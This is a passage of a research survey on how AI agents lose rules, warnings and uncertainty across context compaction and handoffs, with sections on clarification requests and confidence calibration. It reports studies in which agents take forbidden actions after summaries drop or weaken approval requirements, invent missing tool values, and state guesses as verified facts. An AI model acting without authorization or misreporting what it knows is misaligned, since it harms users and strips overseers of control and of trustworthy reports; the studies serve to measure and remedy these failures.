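Results were much better when a separate model, rather than the summarizer, kept track of the user's rules. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives and judges whether an instruction would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. If so, it adds a one-sentence version to a list, which software attaches to the next summary. This extractor kept between 90% and 95% of the inserted rules, and the models then made the right choice 93% to 96% of the time, about as often as when the user had just stated the rule. Because the extractor handles one message at a time, it doesn't have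 to fit the rules into the same limited space as a summary of 100,000 tokens of work.

As described, the extractor adds rules to the list but never removes any. If the engineer in the billing example later approved a change to the production table, the old ban would stay on the list. The extractor also finds rules by reading the user's messages, so in a team of agents it would have to read an orchestrator's instructions the same way.

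Chen tested a simpler version, in which software copies the policy word for word into the context after every compaction. The copy took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero, and the models still completed 99% of the actions the policy allowed. In the inbox test, restating the rule still left 13 sessions with deletions. That test was harder in one respect, because its agents kept working through the inbox after compaction and had many chances to break the rule, while Chen's agents had to make only one decision.

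### Good scores can hide lost rules

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) looked for damage from compaction in three long tests. Agents had to reproduce research papers (PaperBench), rebuild a program from its behavior and documentation (ProgramBench), or train a small language model (PostTrainBench). The researchers forced compaction at points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens.

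Scores hardly changed with the compaction threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and about twice at the highest. But the older GPT-5.3-Codex, with a window of 400,000 tokens, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more. These comparisons used only three papers and two programs, with two runs per setting, and the PostTrainBench scores varied too much to support a conclusion.

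The scores didn't show that the summaries were dropping rules. ProgramBench forbids agents from copying the original program or using the internet, and requires them to write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out about one of these three rules and the tenth left out about two, even though the prompt had asked for constraints "that should persist". GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.7 rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.5.

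Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries dropped 6.2% of the feature requests, 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent that forgets a requested feature may find it half-built in the code, but the code doesn't show that the user wanted to review each stage.

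It is less clear whether losing rules led to more violations. On ProgramBench, agents later broke 0.6% of the rules missing from their latest summary and 0.3% of those still in it. In the coding sessions, among instructions that became relevant again, agents broke 29% of those dropped and 19% of those preserved. Both differences could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 broke a ProgramBench rule in 12 runs, and in 10 of them it had done so before the first compaction.

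These results are compatible with Chen's, because Chen's scenarios always end with a request to do the forbidden thing. An agent rebuilding a program may never try to download the original, so a missing rule often does no harm. The loss is therefore easy to miss until a user asks for something the rule would have prevented.

### Why saving the history did not help

One compaction method in the Salle study gave the agent a short summary, saved the full history to a file it could search, and told it where to find the file. The study of handoff debt didn't test this combination. Adding the file didn't improve results. On PaperBench, scores stayed about the same for the two models with large context windows and fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

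In Liu's text games, by contrast, players with access to the record recovered much of what chains of notes had lost. The games produced no files, so without the record, a player's discoveries could reach the next player only through the note. Agents on PaperBench can recover much of their progress from the code they have already written, so a saved history adds less.

The agents also got the history in different ways. Liu's software gave the record to whoever wrote the next note, while agents in the Salle study had to decide to open the file. An agent has little reason to search for a rule it doesn't know it has lost. Retrieval worked well in the test by Colaco and Lahjouji, but that test used questions about the missing facts.

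Even an agent that knows something is missing may not look for it properly. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a case study of a coding agent after compaction, describes an agent that noted an earlier investigation was no longer in its context and guessed the result ("the conclusion was probably..."). Another agent searched but found only part of the history, and wrongly concluded that it had "never actually" verified something.

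### Warnings that no longer stop anyone

A summary can also mention a requirement without making clear that it is binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun et al.) describes a request to send a document to a vendor before a deadline. Company policy requires a security review first, and nobody has approved the document. A reviewing agent correctly marks the missing approval as a reason to stop, but the handoff note describes the approval as a formality that can wait until after the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and tries to send the document anyway.

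They break a warning of this kind into four fields:

| Field | What it records | In the billing example |
|---|---|---|
| Stop status | That the action must not go ahead yet | Do not change the production table |
| Prerequisite | What has to happen first | Approval of the change |
| Owner | Who can settle the matter | The engineer in charge |
| Fallback | What the agent may do meanwhile | Work on the test system and report back |

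In the experiments, one agent reviewed the full case, a second wrote a note, and a third chose an action without access to the full policy. The tasks were synthetic, and the analysis included only cases where the reviewer had spotted the problem. When the note passed on the reviewer's finding directly, the warning was never lost. The second agent wrote other notes under conditions meant to make losing the warning more likely, so the failure rates don't show how often ordinary notes fail.

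Notes that left the approval for the next agent to sort out weakened 76.7% of warnings and led to forbidden actions in 60.8% of cases. Repeatedly compressed notes weakened more warnings (97.2%) but led to forbidden actions in only 31.9% of cases. Notes that were compressed but kept the fields weakened 27.8% of warnings and led to no forbidden actions. Whether the executor takes a forbidden action is therefore a poor guide to whether the note weakened the warning.

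Sun and colleagues then tried two fixes on 64 notes, nearly all of them damaged. One restored the missing fields. The other left the note unchanged and told the executor to check for authorization before acting.

| Repair | Executor recognized the reason to stop | Executor chose the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four fields restored | 99.2% | 0% |
| All restored except the stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
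| All restored except one of the other fields | 90.6% to 92.2% | 0% |
| Authorization check, note unchanged | 77.3% | 1.6% |

In a related test, adding only the stop status to newly written notes cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the prerequisite cut them to 73.4%. An executor told that an approval is missing may still act without it.

The executor's instructions explain part of this. They told it to treat the note as authoritative, to choose a safe alternative if the note contained an explicit reason to stop, and to treat caveats as non-blocking, so an executor that read about a "formality" and went ahead was following instructions. The 85.2% therefore shows how much harm a weakened note can do when an agent takes notes at face value, not how often agents ignore warnings. The same instructions made it likely that an explicit stop label would work. They don't affect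 the finding that the notes had lost the warning, which the study measured separately.

Models also differed greatly in how often they chose a forbidden action. Across all conditions in the main experiment, GPT-5.4-mini never chose one, though 22.7% of its notes had weakened the warning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning on, chose one in 58.3% of cases.

With the authorization check, 95.3% of the notes were still damaged. If the executor passes its note on, the next agent may not be told to make the same check. Restoring the fields helps every later reader, but it requires access to the original warning.

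### What each remedy repairs

| Remedy | What it repairs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Separate fact store | Exact values that an agent looks up | Anything the agent doesn't know to ask about |
| Prompt that asks the summarizer to keep rules | Some missing rules | Most of them, in the long chats tested |
| Rules kept apart and attached to every summary | The presence of the rule | An agent that disregards it, and rules that no longer apply |
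| Full history saved to disk | Any lost detail, once an agent finds it | An agent that doesn't realize something is missing |
| Four fields restored in the note | The force of a warning for every later reader | Problems that no earlier agent identified |
| Authorization check before acting | The action at that step | The damaged note |

Combining two of these makes sense for the ban in the billing example. Software could attach the ban, with all four fields, to every note, and the tool that edits the production table could still check for approval. Including the ban in the note would keep the coder from planning a repair that the tool will block.

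The charge IDs could go in a fact store. None of these remedies is designed for the two unexplained charges, because they aren't a rule and the coder wouldn't know to look them up. The coder would learn about them, and about the investigator's 70% confidence in the diagnosis, only if the investigator thought them worth mentioning.

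## Requests for clarification

An agent that receives an unclear note can ask about it. In their 1991 chapter "Grounding in Communication", the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described how people in conversation keep checking that they understand each other well enough for their current purpose, a process they called grounding. "The payment module" may be specific enough for a progress report, but the coder in the billing example needs to know which function to change. A nod or a correct reply shows the speaker that the listener understood, while a clarification request gives the speaker a chance to explain an unclear message. The writer of a handoff note can't see the reader nod, so a misunderstanding gets fixed only if the reader notices a problem.

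### When a question is worth its cost

Questions take time, so an agent shouldn't ask about everything. Decision theory offers a rule based on the value of information, which is to ask when the expected saving exceeds the cost of the question:

p × a × L > c

An agent should ask for clarification when p × a × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that it has misread the task, L is the work it would lose by going ahead with a misreading, a is the chance that the answer prevents the loss, and c is the work that asking takes. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a coding agent has misread its task, which would lead to 40 steps of rework, and an 80% chance that an answer would prevent the rework. Asking then saves 0.3 × 0.8 × 40 = 9.6 steps on average, so the agent should ask if the question takes 5 steps. If the other values stay the same, asking stops being worthwhile when the chance of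 a misreading is below about 16%.

The rule's result depends on how accurately the agent estimates p. A coder that estimates its chance of error at 10% when it is really 30% expects to save 3.2 steps and goes ahead without asking. The result also depends on how much harm an error would do. If a wrong edit to customers' live records does as much harm as 1,000 wasted steps, even a 1% chance of a misreading justifies asking.

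### How often models ask

Failing to ask for clarification accounted for 6.8% of the failures that Cemri and colleagues labelled. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents hold back when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair but not the other, which has a single change, such as a missing detail, that makes going ahead wrong. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or never acts scores zero.

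Of 17 models released up to spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. The best score was 69.4% on tasks with a missing detail and 53.3% on tasks with an ambiguous instruction. Refusing counted the same as asking, so a model could score well without asking a useful question.

The models were also no more cautious when the stakes were higher, holding back about as often on tasks that would change something as on tasks that only called for a report. In one case, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. When the problem became apparent partway through a task, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had received the evidence in a tool's output.

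Some agents make up missing information when they should ask for it. Liu and colleagues cite Noisy-ToolBench, a test in which agents invented missing values for tool calls. A coding agent whose tool requires a table name could likewise guess and enter the production table.

The newest models are much more careful than earlier ones when they can see that a request is ambiguous. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on requests such as "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when two reservations matched. When the search showed only one reservation but gave the total as two, 36 earlier models went ahead with the request in 54% of runs on average. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra looked up the second record every time and never went ahead.

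When the search returned only the first match, with no sign of another, those three models acted in 93% to 100% of runs, which was reasonable given what they could see. A note in the result that other records might match cut the rate to between 3% and 14%. Zhao and colleagues also prove that if an agent can't tell two situations apart by reading, it is equally likely to act without asking in both. The same is true of handoffs. A handoff note that leaves out the two unexplained charges can look exactly like one from an investigator who explained every charge, so the coder would have to ask about exceptions every time.

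### Doubt about the request and doubt about the action

Whether an agent should ask for clarification depends on what it is unsure about. A coding agent that doubts the retry code is at fault should run a test, but it should ask if it doesn't know whether the job includes correcting old records. A single confidence score doesn't distinguish these two kinds of doubt.

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents give two scores at each step. Before choosing an action, the agent rated its doubt about the request from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (critical details missing). If the score was 0.5 or more, it had to ask for clarification. It then rated its confidence in the action separately. The method requires a longer prompt but no training.

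The tests used versions of a shopping task and a household task in which half the requests lacked a detail. The measure was F1, which combines the share of questions that were needed with the share of incomplete requests that prompted a question. Averaged over five models, F1 on the household task was 73% higher with the two scores than with a single confidence score.

The two-score method's F1 scores are still poor, averaging 0.68 on the household task and 0.46 on the shopping task. An agent that asked every time would get about 0.67, because half its questions would be needed and it would miss none. The extra prompting may also distract the agent. Across all five benchmarks, including three with no details removed, average task success fell from 28.6% with one score to 27.0% with two. Matsnev found that in some failed runs the agent had spent much of its reasoning debating whether the request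 was complete.

### How late a question still helps

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how the value of an answer changes during a task. They removed one piece of information from each request, prevented the agent from asking questions, and supplied the missing piece in a user message at a set point. They chose these points based on the number of steps the same model needed with full instructions. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas contains short tool-use tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro contains software repair tasks.

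| Benchmark and missing information | Full instructions | Answer at 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| MCP-Atlas, input data | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input data | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

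On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal helped a great deal at the start of a task but not at all by 70% of the way through. Gulati and colleagues conclude that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none, but in their software repair results, even an answer at 90% was better than no answer. Each row is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so differences of a few points mean little.

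They explain the decline by commitment, meaning that an answer can save less work as more of the agent's work comes to depend on a guess. In the example above, if half of the coder's work already depends on its reading of the task, the answer saves at most 4.8 of the 9.6 steps, which is no longer enough to make up for the 5 steps the question takes.

In a separate test, three models could ask questions at any time during simulated office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude 50%. On MCP-Atlas, that would have been too late for most questions about the goal. Claude's questions were also vaguer, such as "Could you clarify what format you'd like the output in?" These models are about a year old, and the tasks were so hard that GPT-5.2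 completed only 3% and Claude 11%, so the test is weak evidence about which way of asking works better.

### Several agents and one person

Protocols such as A2A let a task pause until an answer arrives, but one person may have questions waiting from many agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this as a scheduling problem. In each period, an agent can search existing records for the missing detail or work on other parts of its task, and it can have a question waiting while it does either. The person is available only some of the time and, when available, answers one question per period.

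An agent should sometimes ask sooner if it has other work to do, because the answer can arrive while it works. If it has nothing else to do, it may as well search first. It also helps to keep searching after asking and to withdraw the question if the agent finds the answer. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses a person's time.

Which question a person should answer first depends on what else is waiting. In one example, task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has a 10% chance. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can settle, the person should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for the third task. A ranking that scores each question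 separately would put A and B in the same order in both cases, so it would get one of them wrong.

Wang and colleagues propose a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its cost was on average within 0.07% of the optimum and 18% to 31% below that of three simple rules. They also had GPT-6.1 Sol carry out purchasing tasks with a scripted person answering its questions. When the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, the policy cost 11% less than one that ignored competition between the agents. Results varied widely across the ten sets of tasks behind that figure, but their mathematical model had predicted a similar saving. That model assumes that every answer is correct and that agents never act on a guess.

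### Training a model to ask

A model needs to learn both when to ask and what to ask. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small separate model, a clarifier, to question the user on an agent's behalf. Training works as follows:

1. After the agent uses a tool, the clarifier reads the conversation and produces several candidate questions. It can also decline to ask.
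2. A simulated user who knows the true goal answers each question, giving details only if the question is specific and relevant.
3. Software compares the probability that the clarifier gives to the text of the true goal before and after each exchange. The rise in log probability, averaged over the goal's tokens, is the reward. Declining to ask earns zero, and an exchange that makes the true goal seem less likely earns a negative reward.
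4. Training makes the questions with above-average rewards more likely in future.

The simulated user has to be strict, because if it revealed the goal in reply to any question, the clarifier could earn high rewards by asking vague questions.

The trained clarifier raised the average success rate of five agents handling retail and airline requests from 23.6% to 27.3%, asking 1.2 questions per task. A larger untrained clarifier asked 2.6 and lowered success slightly. Much of the trained clarifier's gain came from the airline test, which had only 50 tasks. Deng and colleagues also tried rewarding questions that another model judged to be good. For the one agent they tested this way, the success rate was 13.2%, compared with 15.4% with no clarifier and 17.8% with the information reward. This suggests that a question can be judged good without getting the agent any information it needs.

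Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, train a model that answers questions about documents and tables, with separate rewards for when to ask for clarification and what to ask. To score what the model asks, a fixed copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply. If the reply raises the probability from 20% to 60%, the gain is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1 nats, which is multiplied by a weight of 0.3 to give a reward of about 0.33. The copy stays fixed so that the scoring doesn't change as the model learns.

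The reward for when to ask uses labels that mark each query as ambiguous or clear:

| Query | Model asks | Model does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

On a test about financial tables, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on example conversations never asked for clarification. After training with these rewards, it asked for clarification on about 87% of the ambiguous queries and 26% of the clear ones. Only about 16% of the queries in that dataset are ambiguous, so these rates imply about 14 necessary questions and 22 unnecessary ones per 100 queries.

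Both methods require the true goal or answer during training and rely on simulated users. Neither model learned from people who misunderstood the question or didn't know the answer.

### Asking another agent

Most research on clarification requests is about agents asking people. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how two copies of a model question each other. Each copy had half the information needed to solve a puzzle, which one agent could usually solve when given all of it. Pairs that failed were less likely to have asked each other for a specific fact, and they often stated as fact things that neither had been told.

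Sun and colleagues added four instructions, which told the agents to stick to known facts, ask their partner for missing ones, combine both halves of the information and recheck the answer. Together, the instructions closed 38% of the gap between the pairs and a single agent that had all the information. Without the instruction to ask, they closed 18%. The margins of error overlap, so the benefit of the instruction to ask is uncertain.

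A third party can also ask for clarification. In *AgentAsk*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a clarifier that checks every message between agents and can question either the sender or the receiver. It raised average scores by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points in four multi-agent systems running on GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model. One question resolved 82.5% of cases where a detail was missing, but only 58.3% of those where agents used the same name for different things. A case counted as resolved if the clarifier saw no need to ask again. Most of the problems were self-contained exercises in mathematics, general knowledge and code, so an agent could often work out a missing detail for itself. Some of the improvement may have come from the clarifier spotting mistakes rather than clarifying messages.

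A subagent may need to question its instructions. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), a subagent ends its turn by choosing "finish", "revise" or "stop". A subagent that chooses "revise" asks the orchestrator for a different task or more resources and explains why this would help. The orchestrator is well placed to answer because it set the task and the budget.

Other questions are harder to answer because the agent being asked may not have the missing fact. The partner in the puzzles always had it, and so did the agent with the maintenance manual in the experiment where asking first worked so well. But an orchestrator often has only a summary. If the coder asks whether the two unexplained charges were in a foreign currency, the orchestrator may not know either.

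The answerer may also make up an answer. Suppose it is right 80% of the time and otherwise invents something convincing. Correcting misread tasks then saves an average of 0.3 × 0.8 × 40 = 9.6 steps per question. But in the 70% of cases where the coder had understood the task, a false answer misleads it a fifth of the time, which adds an average of 0.7 × 0.2 × 40 = 5.6 steps per question. The net saving is 4 steps, fewer than asking the question takes. If the answerer admitted when it didn't know, the question would still be worth asking.

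The agent that had the information may also have finished its work and stopped running. Nobody seems to have tested what a successor should do then. One option is to start a new agent with the investigator's full log and have it answer the coder's questions. Fresh agents with the complete record did well in Liu's text games, so the new agent might answer nearly as well as the investigator. Each new agent would have to read a long log, and this option works only if somebody kept the log.

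## Reports of uncertainty

Once an agent has stopped running, its successor can't ask how sure it was, so the agent has to record any doubts in its handoff note. In the billing example, the investigator's 70% confidence is useful to the coder only if it is calibrated, meaning that about seven in ten of the claims the investigator makes with 70% confidence are true.

### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of how far an agent's confidence is from being calibrated is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers group claims by stated confidence, take the gap between confidence and results in each group, and average the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups. Suppose an agent makes 100 claims:

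| Stated confidence | Claims | Right | Gap | Share of claims × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 (60%) | 0 points | 0 |
| 70% | 40 | 24 (60%) | 10 points | 4 |
| 90% | 40 | 28 (70%) | 20 points | 8 |

The ECE is 12 points, or 0.12. A low ECE doesn't make a report useful, because a constant forecast can be perfectly calibrated, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. If this agent reported 64% confidence in every claim, its ECE would be zero, but readers couldn't use the reports to tell its correct claims from its incorrect ones.

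The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, where the result is 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and always stating 50% confidence scores 0.25. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right claim has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and about 0.55 for the agent in the table, so the agent's stated confidence is of very little use for distinguishing right claims from wrong ones.

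### Confidence over a long run

In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) asked agents how confident they were after using tools to work on questions. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.12 on short factual questions (SimpleQA), 0.45 on graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and 0.66 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

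They then trained a simple statistical model to estimate the chance of success from 48 features of the whole run, such as how the probabilities of the agent's words changed from step to step. This cut the ECE to 0.07, 0.10 and 0.03. But on Humanity's Last Exam, the new estimates were hardly better at picking out the right answers (AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64), so most of the improvement in ECE there probably came from lowering every estimate.

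Lin and colleagues studied how confidence changes during a run. An agent running on Qwen2.5-32B, a model from 2024, answered 300 questions that required facts from several documents. At each step, it estimated the chance that its final answer would be right. The ECE over all steps was 0.125, compared with 0.046 for a baseline that used only the number of steps the agent had taken. AUROC was low for both (0.59 for the agent, 0.56 for the baseline). The baseline had the advantage of being fitted to results from other runs. When they corrected the agent's estimates with the same kind of data, the ECE fell to 0.028, though the margins of error overlap.

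The agent's confidence also changed greatly from the first step, when it was 17 points too low, to the sixth, when it was 32 points too high, which the average does not show. Only 15 runs reached the sixth step, and 13 of them failed. The experiments covered four models and runs of up to 50 steps, and across all of them, stated confidence was not consistently a better predictor than the step count. An agent that hands over its work late in a difficult run may therefore be at its most overconfident.

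### How doubt disappears in a chain

A chain of agents can report misleading confidence even if each agent is perfectly calibrated about its own step. Suppose the investigator, the coder and the reviewer each get their own step right 90% of the time, and each step relies on the one before. If their errors are independent, all three steps are right only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). But when asked how confident it is, the reviewer may consider only its own step and answer 90%. The engineer would then expect a 10% failure rate when the actual rate is 27%.

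The agents could avoid this by stating the assumptions behind their numbers. If the coder reports a 90% chance that the repair works provided the diagnosis is right, and passes on the investigator's 70% confidence in the diagnosis, the reviewer can calculate a 63% chance that the diagnosis is right and the repair works.

The 73% changes if the agents tend to fail on the same cases. For two steps with chances of success p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between them, the chance that both succeed is

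p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two steps are each right 90% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are right 85.5% of the time, compared with 81% if the errors were independent. If all three agents fail on exactly the same cases, the whole chain is right 90% of the time, and the reviewer's figure happens to be correct. If their failures never coincide, the chain is right only 70% of the time.

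Lin and colleagues found that multiplying the success rates of individual steps underestimated agents' overall success on long tasks in a simulated household, because successful steps tended to occur together. On shorter chains of questions, multiplying the agents' stated confidence in each step overestimated overall success, because the agents were overconfident at each step.

Shared errors help a chain, but they make agreement less informative. Suppose three reviewers, each right 90% of the time, all approve a repair that had a 50% chance of working before the review. If their errors are independent, the odds that the repair works are 729 to 1. If they always make the same mistakes, the odds are 9 to 1, as with a single reviewer. Agents that run on the same model, or that have read one another's messages, can easily be closer to the second case. Lin and colleagues describe one remedy, which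 is to test whether each agent would have voted differently without the others' messages and give less weight to votes that would have changed.

### Errors that spread and errors that stop

The 73% also assumes that no agent corrects a mistake. Ganguly and colleagues cite *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026), which models the spread of errors as transitions between states. In a simple invented example, an agent that receives correct work gets its step right 90% of the time, and one that receives faulty work repairs it 20% of the time. The work is right 90% of the time after the first agent, 83% after the second and 78% after the third. In a very long chain, the figure levels off at 67%.

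The same rates can't apply to every message, because a receiver may adopt one claim and reject the next. Ganguly and colleagues estimate the risk separately for each agent in a finished run. Their method, IE-Prop, reads what the sender wrote and what the receiver did with it. It then estimates the log-odds that the receiver is wrong (the logarithm of the chance of being wrong divided by the chance of being right) as

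b + (1 − r)δ₀ + rδ₁

Here b is the estimate from the receiver's own signals, r is the estimated chance that the sender was wrong, and δ₀ and δ₁ are the effects of the exchange if the sender was right or wrong. Suppose b is −1, which means a 27% chance of error, and r is 0.5. If the coder adopts the investigator's claim, the effects might be −1 and 2, and the coder's risk of error rises to 38%. If the coder visibly overturns the claim, the effects might be 1 and −2, and its risk falls to 18%. An earlier method, PropUQ-MAS, also accounts for whether the receiver accepted the message, but in its formula a riskier sender can never lower the receiver's risk.

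In tests on mathematics and medical questions, IE-Prop's AUROC for detecting the final agent's errors was on average about 0.05 higher than that of a baseline that ignored the sender's message and used only the receiver's own task, output and signals. In chains, tracking the risk from the first agent onward raised AUROC by 0.024 compared with using only the previous agent's own signals. All the teams had four agents using small Qwen3 models. With the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters, PropUQ-MAS did better than IE-Prop in chains when both methods used the model's word probabilities. With the smallest, IE-Prop was close to guessing on the medical questions. IE-Prop also needs the receiver's finished output, so an engineer can use it to choose which run to check, but it can't warn the coder before the coder acts.

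### Confidence laundering

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, describe how an uncertain decision turns into a plain statement at a handoff. For example, one agent may assign 95% probability to one of three search queries, while another splits 36%, 34% and 30% among the same three. If both send their first choice, the next agent receives identical queries. It can judge whether the query looks sensible, but it can't tell from the text that the second agent almost chose differently.

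The investigator's poor note, "The double charges come from the retry code", also stated a 70% diagnosis as fact. A complete command or a neatly filled field can make this problem worse, because it looks as if somebody has checked it. The weakened warnings described earlier are the opposite error, in which a handoff makes a firm rule sound optional.

Shi and colleagues measured what a handoff preserves. They had a small Qwen model answer each question 20 times by searching the web, and counted the model as uncertain if its answers varied widely in meaning. They then tested how well a second component could tell from four kinds of handoff whether the model had been uncertain.

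| What the handoff contains | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 0.62 | 70% |
| The answer and an uncertainty score | 0.67 | 77% |
| The answer and a written description of the uncertainty | 0.79 | 79% |
| The answer and data from the model's internal state | 0.87 | 89% |

Under the paper's strict definition, the model was uncertain on about 79% of the questions. If the test used the same definition, always answering "uncertain" would have been as accurate as the written description.

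They use the last row to argue that agents should pass on an internal representation of their uncertainty. This could be a few vectors that the receiving model reads alongside the text, or part of the sender's working state. It might preserve competing answers, conflicting evidence and other details that a single number would leave out.

The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. The second component only had to sort answers into certain and uncertain, which the sender could have done itself with the same internal data and then sent the result as a number. The score in the second row was therefore poor, but a better one might have been enough for this task. The second component also didn't have to act on how it sorted the answers. In a separate comparison, Shi and colleagues found that receivers were less overconfident when they got an uncertainty signal, for every model tested.

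### Passing on the alternatives

The same group then built a system in which a receiver has to use the internal data. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, gave one agent private evidence about a question. It passed on a list of candidate answers, each with a weight and some of the model's internal data about that answer. The receiver never saw the private evidence but got new public evidence in stages. At each stage, a small trained component updated the weight of each candidate:

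new weight ∝ [(1 − α) × inherited weight + α × weight from the new evidence] × e^ρ

The factor α sets how much to trust the new evidence, ρ raises or lowers a candidate's weight, and the weights are then rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose the investigator passes on 70% for the retry code and 30% for some other cause, and a new test on its own would favour the other cause by 80% to 20%. With α at 0.5 and no adjustment from ρ, the retry code falls to 45% and the other cause rises to 55%. A coder that had received only "the retry code, 70%" could lower its confidence but might not know what else to consider.

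LProp gave better answers and a higher AUROC than four earlier methods on all four kinds of question tested, with both Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. Some margins were tiny. On mathematics questions with Qwen, LProp scored 0.895 and the best alternative scored 0.892. Other margins were large, but the earlier methods sometimes did poorly. On the same questions with Mistral, all four had an AUROC below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. LProp also processed 61% fewer tokens than a method in which the agent reflects on its answer in writing.

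LProp corrected more initially wrong answers than versions that passed on only the probabilities or a 128-token text summary, so the internal data helped. But only the model that produced the data can use them. Agents from different companies could not exchange them through a standard such as A2A, and an engineer could not read them to see what the investigator was uncertain about. The component also needs training for each setting.

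### Training agents to report a number

A probability is easier to exchange if it is accurate and the receiver knows how to use it. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, used a method called MASCAL to train agents to report accurate probabilities and to use the ones they receive. Each report contains the subtask, the answer, the rationale or evidence for it, and the probability that the answer is right.

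After answering, an agent writes a short analysis of what could be wrong and ends with a marker for high or low confidence. Software turns the strength of the model's preference between the two markers into a probability. Training then works as follows:

1. The agent makes eight attempts at each question. A right answer in the correct format earns 1 and anything else earns 0. Training makes the reasoning and tool use in above-average attempts more likely.
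2. The written analysis earns a separate reward of 1 − (Y − c)², where c is the stated probability and Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An agent that is right 70% of the time earns 0.79 on average by stating 70% and only 0.70 by stating 100%, so honesty pays.
3. A further penalty adjusts the probability directly towards the results.
4. Once the first agent is trained, it stops changing and writes reports for the second, which learns in the same way. Software also hides the first agent's probability and checks which of the second agent's words become more or less likely. Those words get more weight in training, so the second agent learns most from the decisions in which it used the probability.

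Fan and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B in four set-ups. In the first, one agent answers part of a question and a second agent searches further to complete the answer. In the second, the agent completing the answer receives two independent reports on the same part. In the other two, an agent reviews a complete solution to a logic or mathematics problem. The table gives the average accuracy of the final answers.

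| System | Handoff | Two reports | Logic review | Mathematics review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, trained for accuracy | 50.5% | 50.5% | 71.5% | 72.8% |
| Team, trained for accuracy, no confidence passed | 47.5% | 54.8% | 73.9% | 72.9% |
| Best of four other training or confidence methods | 49.8% | 56.3% | 69.5% | 71.9% |
| MASCAL | 59.0% | 61.5% | 76.6% | 78.7% |
| MASCAL, confidence hidden from the receiver | 50.0% | 55.0% | 76.3% | 77.4% |
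| MASCAL, random confidence | 49.3% | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.1% |

MASCAL also improved calibration. In the handoff set-up, the Brier score of the final answer's confidence was 0.45 for the team trained only for accuracy, far worse than the 0.25 from always reporting 50% confidence. With MASCAL, it was 0.19. On mathematics, the score fell from 0.26 to 0.08.

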